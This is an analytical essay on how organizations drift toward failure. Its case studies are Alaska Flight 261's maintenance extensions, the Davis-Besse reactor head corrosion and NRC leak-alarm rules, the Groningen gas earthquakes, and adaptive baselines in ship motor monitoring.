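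Alaska's jackscrew had two layers of protection. Greasing prevented wear, and the end play check was supposed to catch it if greasing failed. The NTSB pointed out that doing either one less often made the other more important, and Alaska extended the intervals for both. The NTSB's evidence on motive is weaker. Fewer checks save money, and shift notes from 1997 show pressure to get an airplane out of the hangar, but the known paperwork does not explain why Alaska made most of the extensions.

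Rasmussen's main recommendation was to find the boundaries of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near them. He thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

### Turner, Snook and Dekker

The British sociologist Barry Turner had described the slow approach to disaster, which he called the incubation period, almost two decades earlier in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). During this period, events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate, and people either miss them or misread them. Turner focused more on information than on economic pressure, and the history of Flight 261 includes a good example of the pattern he described. In 1984 the manufacturer, by then McDonnell Douglas, told airlines that three jackscrews had worn out early, probably for lack of grease, and repeated its advice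 to grease them every 600 hours. After another case, it repeated the advice in a 1991 letter, which the NTSB confirmed Alaska's maintenance department received. Alaska was then greasing every 1,200 hours, and it extended the interval twice more.

Scott Snook studied how US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, and he called the underlying process practical drift. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarizes it as local units adapting the rules to suit their circumstances and so moving away from the central design. This can happen without any change to the written rules. Boeing estimated that greasing the jackscrew and related parts properly took about 4.5 person-hours, but the mechanic who last did the job on the Flight 261 airplane thought it took about one. He answered "I don't" when investigators asked how he could tell that he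 had done it properly.

Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) builds on this work. Like Rasmussen, he attributes drift to scarcity and competition, and like Vaughan in her account of normalization of deviance, he stresses that normal people doing normal work can produce it. He puts more weight than they do on technology whose behavior nobody fully understands, and on the part that regulators and other protective bodies play. The second point is particularly useful for understanding Flight 261. The FAA approved Alaska's extended maintenance intervals, and the last greasing interval was shorter than the one the manufacturer recommended. The regulator and the manufacturer should have provided a fixed standard, but their standards had shifted too.

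### Is drift visible only afterwards?

After an airplane crash, it is easy to pick out the decisions that point toward it and connect them into a path, even though the same people made many other decisions that didn't lead to an accident. Rasmussen's evidence has this weakness because he drew on court reports from accidents such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, which don't show how many other companies changed in the same way without an accident. He acknowledged that commercial success in a competitive market involves working at the edges of accepted practice. Successful organizations therefore adapt in much the same way as the ones that fail.

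For a partial comparison, US Airways greased its jackscrews every 2,500 hours, about as rarely as Alaska, yet inspections after the crash found no reportable problems on its 62 airplanes of this type, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). Inspectors found such problems on six of Alaska's 34. The NTSB later found that only three Alaska jackscrews, including the one that failed, had worn abnormally fast. Greasing every eight months was evidently enough for most airplanes if mechanics did it properly.

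The immediate problem on Flight 261 was poor greasing. The screw's last scheduled greasing was only four months before the crash, but investigators found no usable grease on its working part, and the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* notes that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. The NTSB still called the longer greasing interval a direct cause of the excessive wear, because it left less room for a missed or poorly done greasing. The schedule called for three greasings between the 1997 check and the crash, compared with about 18 at the 1987 interval. The extra greasings would have given mechanics more chances to do the job properly, although a plugged passage or a mechanic who misunderstood the task could have spoiled many of the 18 too.

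Robert Long, a critic of the concept, asked in *The Seduction of Drift in Safety* (2024) what the drift is supposed to be from and to. The question is fair, and for Flight 261 only the starting point is clear, because it was documented. In 1996 anyone could have compared Douglas's lubrication interval of 600 to 900 hours with Alaska's 2,550 and asked for the engineering that justified the difference. But they could not have shown that 2,550 hours would lead to a crash, and for most airplanes it didn't. The NTSB later concluded that even the manufacturer's intervals for the wear check, 7,000 or 7,200 hours, had been too long.

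I think the theory is more useful for raising a question than for predicting an accident. The NTSB used it in roughly that way, making recommendations that don't depend on predicting which drift will end in disaster. It asked the FAA to require technical data for every changed task on a critical part, to take account of the original designers' assumptions, and to leave a margin for missed or poor maintenance.

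### Attempts to measure drift

To predict more than this, researchers would have to measure an organization's position and its boundaries before an accident. One approach is system dynamics, which simulates how quantities such as workload, budget and risk affect one another over time. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, applied it to the safety culture of NASA's manned space program. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a 2017 conference paper, turns Rasmussen's diagram into such a simulation. Pressure for better performance shifts the boundary of acceptable performance, and the simulated organization ends up "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of catastrophe. The simulation reproduces the behavior Rasmussen described, which shows that his mechanism is coherent. But because the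 model is built from his assumptions, it can hardly be independent evidence that real organizations follow them.

Software is easier to measure because it records its own activity. Brooker (2014) applied Rasmussen's boundaries to running large computer systems, replacing workload with engineering effort. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) proposed a program, called an observer, that tracks how far a system has moved from a fixed reference and whether it is heading toward a limit.

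Krasnovsky's example is the retry. When one program's request to another fails, it can try again, which often rescues the request but adds work for the whole system. Operators may therefore limit retries to a share ρ of all attempts. If the actual share is r, the remaining margin is m = ρ − r, and any change in it splits into two parts:

Δm = Δρ − Δr

With 100 first attempts and 20 retries, r is 16.7 percent, which is 33.3 points below a limit of 50 percent. If the operators lower the limit to 20 percent, the margin shrinks to 3.3 points even though the software's behavior hasn't changed. An alarm that reports only the margin cannot distinguish this from a real rise in retries. The observer can, and it also shows whether r is rising or falling.

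Krasnovsky tried the observer on eight recorded runs with scripted faults, while engineers' changes split, merged and replaced parts of the software. Of 362 cases, the observer had enough data to assess 304, and it assessed all of those correctly. A version that ignored the software changes got 80 right. A simpler version that tracked the changes but used plain percentages also got 304, so the improvement came from keeping the measurements comparable, not from the elaborate mathematics.

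A separate experiment, with 250 pairs of runs, tested whether that mathematics could detect drift sooner. In one run of each pair, Krasnovsky gradually shifted processor time among 11 software components, and in the other he made no such shift. He compared two versions of a monitoring chart that adds up weighted past deviations, much as CUSUM does. One version used each component's raw share of processor time, and the other used logarithms of the ratios between shares, so that a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts much like a rise from 10 to 20. Both detected all 250 shifts. The log-ratio version was earlier in 207 pairs, tied in 40 and later in three, with an average lead of about 50 seconds.

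It also gave more false alarms in the undisturbed runs, nine against six. A stricter threshold reduced them to six but shortened the lead to about 39 seconds. The experiment compared two ways of expressing the same data, so it does not show that the observer beats ordinary alarms. Krasnovsky acknowledges other limitations. The experiment did not measure how much warning engineers would get before a service failed, or whether acting on the warning would help. The limits on retries were administrative, with no established link to actual failure, and the experiment did not measure the pressures that Rasmussen thought caused drift.

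The method also needs a lot of data. In the retry runs, the software supplied a reading every ten seconds, whereas Alaska's mechanics checked the accident airplane's end play in 1993, 1995 and 1997.

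## The Davis-Besse reactor and leaks that stayed below the limit

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, known as the head. Only a thin stainless steel liner still held back the cooling water, which runs at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The liner was designed to protect the head from corrosion, not to hold back water at that pressure.

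The acid came from the cooling water. Operators of pressurized water reactors add boric acid to it because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The control rods enter through nozzles in the head. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists corrosion but can crack. Water escaping through a crack flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry acid crystals do little harm, but wet acid can corrode carbon steel quickly. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), most of the damage probably came from one long crack in nozzle 3.

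A contractor had been repairing the cracked nozzle, and when workers withdrew the cutting machine, the nozzle tipped over. About six and a half inches of steel should have held it upright. The plant's staff examined the area around it and found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. A later summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, describes the discovery as a near miss that happened by chance.

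### What the leak limit was for

Some leakage is normal in a reactor, for instance around valves. Operators measure the leakage they can trace to a known source and subtract it from the total. The remainder is called unidentified leakage, and most US pressurized water reactors must keep it at or below 1 gallon a minute, or 1,440 gallons a day.

This level threshold had two sensible purposes. An NRC document on calculating leak rates describes the limit as a way to find cracks early, because a crack can grow slowly until it reaches a critical size and then suddenly open. If operators don't know where the water is coming from, they must assume that it may be coming through a crack. The NRC also explained in guidance on leak detection that operators can quickly notice a rise in leakage when background leakage is low.

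Neither purpose covers a small leak that drips acid onto steel for months. Tests representing a leaking nozzle had shown that acid solutions could remove about 4 inches of steel a year. The task force warned that this could happen at leak rates far below 1 gallon a minute, too low for existing detectors to measure directly. At that speed acid would get through the head in

6.63 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.7 years

or about 20 months. Davis-Besse had a refueling shutdown in April 2000, and the next one began in February 2002, 22 months later. The whole cavity could in principle have formed between two inspections, although deposits on the head in 2000 suggest that the leak was older.

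The industry had considered this hazard in 1993 and concluded that inspectors walking around the plant would see boric acid well before the head became unsafe. The NRC agreed, but encouraged plants to install more sensitive leak detection as a second line of defense. By 2002, no plant had installed a system designed to detect nozzle leaks.

### Who saw the signs

The task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC could have prevented the damage, because people in all three had relevant information.

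| Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Plant staff | Leaks kept recurring, and acid had at least twice done more damage at the plant than expected | Treated symptoms and put off repairs |
| The NRC's senior resident inspector | Boric acid lay on the head in spring 2000 | Did not tell his supervisor or investigate |
| Other NRC inspectors | Several signs had pointed to an active leak for years | Reviewed some of them separately |
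| Some NRC staff | Tests had shown corrosion of about 4 inches a year | Did not make the results widely known in the agency |

Someone showed the inspector a picture of the reactor head with rust on it as well as white boric acid powder. The GAO (2004), which audits federal agencies for Congress and was then called the General Accounting Office, reproduced the picture in its investigation.

Each of these people could find an innocent explanation. Flanges above the head also leaked on reactors of this make, so acid on the head did not necessarily come from a cracked nozzle. Engineers expected the deposits to be dry and therefore fairly harmless. They worried mainly that the deposits would hide signs of a nozzle leak. Even a clear view could not have shown how far a nozzle had cracked, and at Davis-Besse the view was restricted by insulation only about 2 inches above the center of the head.

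A hypothetical calculation shows what they lost by judging the signs separately. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the head is corroding, and that each of four signs is three times as likely to appear if it is corroding as if it isn't. One sign raises the chance to about 3 percent, too low for most managers to shut down a reactor. All four together multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81, and raise the chance to 45 percent. The real signs were not independent, since one leaking flange could account for several of them, so the true figure would be lower. But checking whether a flange could explain them all also required considering the signs together.

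The task force found that the NRC had failed to do this. Managers in the responsible regional office were concentrating on other plants under closer scrutiny. Engineering resources at FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, were strained, and the company tended to treat symptoms to minimize disruption to production. There was similar pressure to protect production in the Flight 261 case.

The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reached much the same conclusion as the task force. NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognize how important they were or fully pass them on. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the GAO's report lacked a balanced perspective. The complaint is not very persuasive on this point, because the NRC's own task force had said something similar two years earlier.

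### The negotiated delay

In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found extensive cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks are more dangerous than lengthwise ones because the nozzle can break off. The finding led the NRC to ask the plants at highest risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by December 31. By the end of November, every other plant built by Davis-Besse's manufacturer had found cracks of one kind or the other.

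FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refueling shutdown in the spring of 2002. NRC staff began preparing an order to close the plant by the end of December, but FirstEnergy supplied more information and the two sides settled on February 16. In return FirstEnergy had to take steps to reduce the risk of a nozzle failure and examine every nozzle with methods that could see inside the metal. The GAO later found that the NRC had miscalculated the risk to the public of letting the plant run on, according to CBS News' *Nuke Plant Risk Miscalculated?*

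The delay lasted 47 days. Even at 4 inches a year, acid would have removed only about half an inch of steel in that time, so a December inspection would probably have found most of the same cavity. But the delay kept the reactor running at full pressure with a badly weakened head. The negotiators were discussing cracked nozzles, and neither side knew about the cavity.

### Rules for a rising leak

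The task force made 51 recommendations, and NRC managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One recommendation led to a deviation alarm for small leaks, but the 1-gallon limit remained in place. The NRC's *Change Notice 05-003* (2005) introduced the alarm for resident inspectors, who work permanently at the plants.

Once a month the inspector takes the unidentified leak rates of the past three months and calculates their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the readings scatter. During the following month the inspector compares each day's leak rate with three triggers:

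- Action Level I: nine readings in a row above μ
- Action Level II: two of three consecutive readings above μ + 2σ
- Action Level III: one reading above μ + 3σ

The first rule is the most relevant to slow change because no single reading has to be unusual. If leakage is steady and each reading is equally likely to fall above or below the mean, the chance that nine given readings will all be above it is 1 in 512.

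An alarm at any level requires the inspector to ask questions but does not shut down the reactor. According to the NRC's *Plant Status* (2008), at Level I the inspector monitors what the plant is doing about the leak. At Level II the inspector also checks the humidity and radioactivity of the air in the containment building and the chemistry of the water in its sump, then talks to a supervisor in the regional office. Level III involves more senior managers. This procedure is probably the best part of the remedy, because it requires one person to compare several weak signs and tell someone else about them.

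The plants' owners wrote their own guidance. An 81-page standard on leakage action levels, dated September 2006, accompanies the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group's *Standard Process and Methods for Calculating RCS [reactor coolant system] Leak Rate* (2007).

This invented example applies the NRC's rules to a leak. Over the past three months, the leak averaged 0.050 gallons a minute with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the triggers are 0.050, 0.070 and 0.080. The readings for the next 16 days are 0.048, 0.051, 0.053, 0.052, 0.056, 0.055, 0.058, 0.061, 0.059, 0.063, 0.071, 0.066, 0.072, 0.078, 0.083 and 0.081.

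The readings on days 2 to 10 are all above the mean, which triggers Level I on day 10. Level II follows on day 13 because two of the last three readings exceed 0.070, and Level III follows on day 15. The leak is then still only about a twelfth of the 1-gallon limit.

### When a leak becomes the baseline

These rules use a moving baseline, so a leak that lasts becomes part of it. Suppose leakage jumps from 0.05 to 0.15 gallons a minute on the first day of a month and stays there, with the same scatter as before. The following table shows what happens as the inspector recalculates.

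| Months since the jump | Mean | Level II trigger | Level III trigger | Alarms at a steady 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.080 | I, II and III |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.180 | 0.228 | I only |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.213 | 0.261 | I only |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.180 | none |

The upper two alarms stop after only one month. The jump raises the mean, but it also makes the three-month record much more scattered, which pushes the triggers far above the leak rate. After three months all the alarms have stopped, while the reactor is still losing 216 gallons a day, or about 79,000 gallons a year.

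A leak that grows slowly enough may never set off an alarm. If it rises by 0.01 gallons a minute over a year, a typical reading will be only about 0.0016 above a baseline taken from the past three months. If the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.010, the chance that nine given readings all exceed the baseline mean is about 1 in 170, compared with 1 in 512 if the leak were not growing. An inspector could hardly tell such an alarm from a false one. With a baseline fixed at the start of the year, the chance would reach about 1 in 5 by the end of the year.

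### Would the rules have caught Davis-Besse?

They might have prompted someone to look, particularly early on, if the leak had noticeably raised the plant's readings within a few weeks. It would be unwise to expect more than that.

The leak may have been too small to show. Unidentified leakage is calculated by subtracting one measured quantity from another, and the errors can be large enough to make the result negative. Under the 2008 instructions, inspectors enter negative results as zero. The task force thought severe corrosion was possible at leak rates too low to measure directly, and statistical analysis cannot detect a leak that the instruments do not register. Some failures also happen without a rising leak as a warning. In its guidance on steam generators, where thin tubes carry the hot reactor water, the NRC notes that a tube can burst after little or no observed leakage.

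Even a clear alarm would have needed a good response. People at Davis-Besse had already found explanations for deposits, rust and recurring leaks, and somebody could have blamed a Level I alarm on a leaking flange as well. But the rules would have made it harder for an inspector to keep the matter to himself, as the one at Davis-Besse did in 2000.

Inspecting the bare metal would have been a more direct safeguard. Cracks at another plant, not a leak alarm, led the NRC to ask for the inspection that finally exposed the cavity.

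### Later changes to the rules

The NRC loosened the upper two triggers in April 2016 after feedback from its regional offices. Level II now required three consecutive readings above μ + 2σ, and Level III required two above μ + 3σ (NRC, 2017). In the invented 16-day series, Level II would trigger on day 15 instead of day 13, and Level III on day 16 instead of day 15. These delays are a small drawback compared with the reduction in false alarms, at least when a leak persists. If readings are independent and follow a bell curve, a daily reading exceeds μ + 3σ by chance about once in two years, while two in a row do so about once in 1,500 years.

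The 2017 edition also improved the process by having inspectors keep a plant at an action level until the operator had found, isolated or repaired the leak. A leak could still raise the baseline, but this could no longer cancel an alarm already triggered. The change would not help with a leak that had risen too slowly to trigger one.

In June 2025 the NRC removed the attachment containing these rules from its inspection manual, while carrying out the ADVANCE Act, a law on nuclear regulation. Inspectors still had a general duty to watch for rising leakage (NRC, *Plant Status*, 2025) but no longer had numerical triggers.

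*Plant Status* (NRC, 2026), which took effect in July 2026, restored detailed guidance on leaks but not the statistical triggers. Inspectors now follow up significant adverse trends, "especially when leakage exceeds 0.1 gpm" (gallons per minute). The manual's revision history does not record how many leaks the old triggers found or how many false alarms they gave, so we can't judge from it whether dropping them was wise. One advantage of the new figure over a three-month average is that a long-lasting leak cannot raise it. A steady leak of 0.15 gallons per minute would stay above it for as long as the leak continued. However, the leak in the 16-day series, which set off all three of the old alarms, would not reach the new figure.

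## The Groningen gas earthquakes as a creeping crisis

By early 2023, gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen had caused almost 1,600 earthquakes. The strongest had a magnitude of only 3.6, but the earthquakes damaged houses across the region, and residents had filed more than 267,000 damage claims, according to *Groningers before Gas* (2023) by the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen. For decades the operator and the government treated the tremors as a minor nuisance. The idea of a creeping crisis fits this history well, though not perfectly.

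Boin and colleagues combine two older views of crises. In one, a crisis is a measurable physical danger, such as a flood. In the other, a crisis exists only once people agree that something they value is under urgent threat. In a creeping crisis, both the danger and the agreement develop slowly, and the danger can be far more advanced than the agreement.

All four parts of their definition appear in Groningen's history: slow development, early signs (which they call precursor events), uneven attention and an insufficient response.

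An acute crisis, such as an explosion, has a clear beginning and end, and almost everyone recognizes it at once. Boin and Lodge distinguish crisis management, where urgency and uncertainty are both high, from risk management, where both are low. A creeping crisis falls between the two because it combines high uncertainty with low urgency.

Groningen differs from this scheme in one respect. Experts there assessed the threat several times, and the people in charge trusted the results too much, whereas Boin and Lodge expect risk managers to find a creeping threat too vague to assess.

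### Tremors and reassurances

Shell and ExxonMobil own NAM, the company that began extracting gas from the field in 1963. The Dutch state took most of the revenue, about 363 billion euros over sixty years.

Residents around Loppersum felt three light tremors in 1976. On December 26, 1986, a stronger earthquake shook the area around Assen, where earthquakes do not occur naturally. Meent van der Sluis, a local geographer, blamed gas extraction. A NAM spokesman called this nonsense. The KNMI, the national meteorological institute, which also monitors earthquakes, denied the connection too. Van der Sluis's argument was weak, as Hans Roest, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, said in 1990, but Roest thought the conclusion was right. A committee that included NAM, the KNMI and the mining regulator finally accepted in 1993 that gas extraction caused earthquakes.

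Vlek (2018) reports in *Induced Earthquakes from Long-Term Gas Extraction in Groningen, the Netherlands* that the earthquakes became more frequent, stronger and more damaging, particularly after 2001. The growing number was itself a warning because, as a rule of thumb, earthquakes one magnitude stronger are about ten times rarer. If small earthquakes become twice as frequent, the chance of a large one roughly doubles too, even if none has happened yet.

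The earthquakes drew little attention outside the province, even after a magnitude 3.5 earthquake near Middelstum in August 2006, the strongest until then, led to more than 400 damage claims. Many residents had also come to regard tremors as normal, and in 2008 a regional newspaper described them as becoming part of life around Loppersum.

The official response in these years was to compensate people for damage. The 1993 committee expected the damage to be slight. NAM would pay for it and could easily afford to. Boin and colleagues warn that dealing effectively with a symptom can make attention fade while the underlying threat keeps growing. That seems to have happened here, as NAM settled damage claims while continuing the gas extraction that caused the earthquakes.

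### An upper limit that kept rising

Officials tolerated the tremors partly because experts had told them how strong an earthquake could get.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Largest magnitude expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 3.0 |
| 1993 | Committee with NAM, the KNMI and the regulator | 3.3 |
| 1998 | KNMI | 3.8 |
| 2004 | KNMI | 3.9 |
| 2012 | State Supervision of Mines, the regulator | impossible to determine from the data |

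In 1997, an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 in neighboring Drenthe had already exceeded the second estimate. Each revision reasonably took account of new evidence, but three increases in 14 years should also have made people doubt the latest figure. The committee of inquiry found that nobody directly involved challenged it between 1998 and 2012.

The KNMI's 2004 study gave an 84 percent probability that the strongest possible earthquake would be no larger than magnitude 3.9, which left about a one-in-six chance that it would be larger. The KNMI had never claimed that 3.9 was an absolute maximum, but NAM's director at the time testified that he had understood it as "a solid upper limit". The inquiry also criticized the KNMI for not correcting people who read its work this way.

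Magnitude was a poor guide to damage because it measures the energy an earthquake releases, not how hard the ground shakes at the surface. Natural earthquakes usually start 10 to 100 kilometers down, while those in Groningen start at about 3 kilometers, under soft clay and peat that can amplify the shaking. The Groningen earthquakes of 2012 and 2018 shook the ground about as hard as the magnitude 5.8 earthquake at Roermond in 1992, which released about 2,000 times as much energy as the stronger of the two. For a long time the region had no network of instruments to measure ground shaking.

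### The Huizinge earthquake

On August 16, 2012, a magnitude 3.6 earthquake struck the village of Huizinge. It lasted longer than earlier ones, and people ran out of their homes. Damage claims rose from tens or hundreds a year to thousands.

Boin and colleagues use the political scientist John Kingdon's term "focusing event" for something that draws everyone's attention, if only briefly. In Kingdon's theory, the public, policymakers and politicians each have their own concerns, which can stay separate for years. A focusing event brings these concerns together and makes action possible.

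Huizinge did this, but its size alone can't explain why. It was only 0.1 magnitude units larger than the 2006 earthquake, so it released only about 1.4 times as much energy, and it was still below the supposed maximum of 3.9. By 2012, residents had an interest group, the Groninger Bodem Beweging, which they had founded in 2009, and this time somebody reexamined the data.

Two employees of State Supervision of Mines analyzed only the earthquakes from the Groningen field, whereas the KNMI had combined them with those from other Dutch gas fields. Within months they concluded that stronger earthquakes were possible and that there were too few data to set a maximum magnitude. NAM, the KNMI and other experts came to agree. The Huizinge earthquake mainly gave people a reason to try this approach. Most of the earthquakes in the analysis had happened before it, so someone could have done the same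 work years earlier.

Claim numbers also rose for reasons other than stronger shaking. Dutch law later reversed the burden of proof, so NAM had to show that an earthquake had not caused the damage. *Groningen Gas* argues that many of the more recent claims, especially from the edges of the field, had little or nothing to do with earthquakes. The total number of claims therefore overstates the physical damage, though it still roughly indicates how many households went through the claims process. Kanis, D'Amore and colleagues (2025), in *Creeping crises and public health*, count these burdensome procedures among the consequences of gas extraction, along with the earthquakes.

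### Who knew what in 2012

By the end of 2012, a few civil servants at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had most of the information needed for a decision. The regulator gave them its first findings in September, and the ministry discussed whether an immediate cut in production was the only quick way to reduce the danger. The only civil servant there with a geological background argued that uncertainty was no reason to wait. A senior colleague decided not to take such uncertain findings to the minister, who was about to leave office.

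In November GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, told the ministry that 27 billion cubic meters a year would be enough to guarantee supply. This was far less than the field was producing. The civil servants did not pass the figure on to the new minister, Henk Kamp.

The regulator did not have the figure either. Harry van der Meijden, an inspector general of mines, testified that he preferred not to know the minimum because it might influence his judgment of what was safe. Not knowing protected his independence, but it also meant the regulator could not point out that a large cut was practical.

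In January 2013 State Supervision of Mines advised reducing production as much and as soon as realistically possible. Kamp commissioned further studies instead. He told parliament that a cut of 20 percent would lower the chance of a magnitude 3.9 earthquake over the next 14 years only from 7 percent to 5.6. This is what one gets by assuming that the risk falls in proportion to production:

7 × 0.8 = 5.6

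On that assumption, a small cut would have reduced the risk only slightly, but cutting gas production from about 50 billion cubic meters to 27 billion would have removed nearly half of it.

### From record production to zero

Production then rose, and 2013 became a record year. In May, GasTerra noticed that output would be unusually high and contacted the ministry, saying it could still influence the total. Civil servants told it to go ahead.

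| Year | Billion cubic meters a year | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 42.5 on average | Cap spread over ten years |
| 2013 | 54 | Actual production |
| 2014 | 42.5 | First cap for a single year |
| 2016 | 27 | Level the prime minister told Shell could probably continue |
| 2017 | 21.6 | Five-year level that a court set aside |
| 2018 | below 12 by 2022, zero by 2030 | Government plan |
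| 2019 | zero in 2022, except in extreme cold | Revised plan |

The ten-year cap allowed very high production in one year as long as other years were lower. From 2010 GasTerra's policy was to get as close to the cap as it could, and it paid bonuses for doing so, which made the limit a sales target. The limit became a target again in 2014. Kamp had first proposed 40 billion cubic meters, but the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wanted more, and the government chose the old average of 42.5. When mild weather reduced demand, Kamp stressed to GasTerra how much the state budget depended on the planned revenue, and great efforts followed to find buyers for the unsold gas.

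Later production cuts depended heavily on people outside the partnership between the state and the oil companies. Local authorities and residents' groups appealed to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which overturned the minister's decision in November 2015 and lowered production. In 2017 the court set aside the minister's next plan because he had not properly weighed residents' safety. The same year another court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM had committed a crime, and Shell and ExxonMobil became much keener to renegotiate.

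In January 2018 a magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck Zeerijp, and the new minister, Eric Wiebes, decided to end production. The earthquake released about half as much energy as the one at Huizinge, but it had a greater effect on policy because the courts had changed what a minister could defend and the state had less to lose. The state's gas revenue had fallen from 15.3 billion euros in 2013 to 3.2 billion in 2017, partly because of the earlier production cuts.

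This sequence only partly supports the claim that people respond to events while ignoring trends. The earthquakes of 2012 and 2018 each led to a decision that the rising trend had not produced, but the nearly identical earthquake of 2006 did not. And for more than a year after Huizinge, the government knew about the danger but set no annual cap on production. Kamp told the inquiry that the missing information would not have changed his decision. If he was right, money was a bigger obstacle than lack of attention. Boin and colleagues allow for this, noting that a society may recognize a creeping crisis and still tolerate it because too many people depend on its cause.

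The inquiry went further and concluded that decision-makers had structurally ignored the interests of Groningen's people and that the state and the companies had failed as a system. It also found that the ministry had used security of supply as a "smokescreen", since the regulator's proposed reductions repeatedly proved feasible. The committee was made up of MPs, who had some interest in showing that ministers had kept parliament uninformed. But it collected more than 630,000 digital documents and heard witnesses under oath, and the civil servants' emails support much of its account.

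Earthquakes will continue for some time after extraction ends, because pressure differences remain underground. In October 2022 a magnitude 3.1 earthquake at Wirdum led to 19 reports of acutely unsafe buildings. Thousands of houses still needed strengthening in early 2023. A creeping crisis also differs from an acute one in that it is harder to declare over.

### A broad concept, recognized late

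Boin and colleagues apply the term "creeping crisis" to climate change, antibiotic resistance, the spread of personal data, disinformation on social media and unrest in North Africa. Critics can fairly ask what it excludes. Boin and colleagues exclude chronic problems such as poverty or congested roads, which people already recognize. They describe a creeping crisis as new and uncertain, with the potential to mobilize a whole society if people understood the danger. This narrows the concept somewhat, but people may not be able to tell whether a threat has that potential until it has done serious damage.

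A further difficulty is that the definition includes an insufficient response. If a government deals with a slow threat properly from the start, the threat never counts as a creeping crisis. A researcher who studies only creeping crises will therefore find a poor response in every case and cannot tell what causes it. Comparing creeping crises with slow threats that governments handled well would help, and Boin and colleagues list successful management as a question for research.

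They also concede that creeping crises are easiest to recognize in hindsight. Many threats are developing at any time, and some go away on their own. Drastic action against an uncertain danger can also make the public lose trust in the government. They recommend looking for anomalies, judging whether each one is dangerous, and removing the dangerous ones without causing new harm. They say that judging the danger needs a clear method, but they don't provide one.

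In Groningen, checking an old forecast would have been a start. In 1990 MIT had put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more within fifty years at less than 10 percent. At least two happened in Groningen by 2006, one of magnitude 3.0 in 2003 and the one of 3.5 at Middelstum. If earthquakes occurred independently and at a steady rate, a 10 percent chance over fifty years would mean an average of about 0.034 such earthquakes in 16 years. The probability of two or more would then be roughly

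0.034² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700. Anyone could have done this calculation in 2006, six years before Huizinge. It would not have predicted the next earthquake, but it would have shown that either the forecast or its assumption of a steady rate was wrong.

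## Ship motor monitoring and baselines that adapt to gradual change

Many automated monitors, like the leak alarms at US reactors, use a moving baseline, usually for good reasons. A short formula gives the growth rate below which such a baseline hides a fault.

### Why monitors update their baselines

A motor runs hotter in summer than in winter. Its parts age, and crews replace fans and sensors. If a monitor kept comparing the motor's readings with those from its first months of service, some of these harmless changes would cause false alarms and others would hide real faults.

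In computer science, concept drift is a change in the patterns that a model learned from its data. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe four forms. Sudden drift happens at once, as when equipment fails. In gradual drift, old and new behavior mix until the new one takes over. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states, which may be too similar for a statistical test to tell apart. In recurrent drift, earlier patterns return, as they do with the seasons. Only the incremental form corresponds to drift in the sense of many small steps.

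Automatic updating also saves work. Redmond magazine's *Redmond Dispatch* (2026) reports that Microsoft has extended self-adjusting thresholds to log data alerts in Azure Monitor, its service for monitoring computer systems, so that administrators need not keep changing static ones. Some evidence suggests that adaptive thresholds also produce fewer false alarms. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, a 2025 preprint, reports a false-positive rate below 1 percent for its own adaptive method and 4.5 percent for static thresholds, but its figures on detection speed are inconsistent, so the comparison deserves limited weight.

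### Forty-five ship motors

Electric propulsion motors on ships usually have temperature sensors on their windings and shut down at a fixed limit. These motors are so large that a hot spot can damage the motor before the nearest sensor reaches the limit. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, tried to give crews an earlier warning.

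They had data from 45 motors on 15 ships, 162 motor-years in all, averaged by the minute. For each motor, they trained a model to predict the winding temperatures from power, speed, torque and cooling conditions. They monitored the residual, the measured temperature minus the predicted one. A large positive residual that lasts suggests overheating.

On several ships, the residuals shifted suddenly. In one case they moved from around zero to around −7°C because maintenance had changed the cooling. An overheating motor would then have to warm by 7°C before its residual returned to zero. A change that made the motor run hotter would instead cause false alarms.

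Tveten and Stakkeland did not retrain the whole model after a shift. They subtracted a single correction from the residuals and tried two ways of updating it:

- **Re-estimation after a detected change.** A version of CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until their total crosses a limit, looks for a shift that has lasted between one and seven days. The program then sets the correction to the average residual over 400 minutes.
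- **A lagged moving average.** The program updates the correction every minute with an exponentially weighted average, in which a reading's weight halves every eight hours. It leaves out the most recent four hours.

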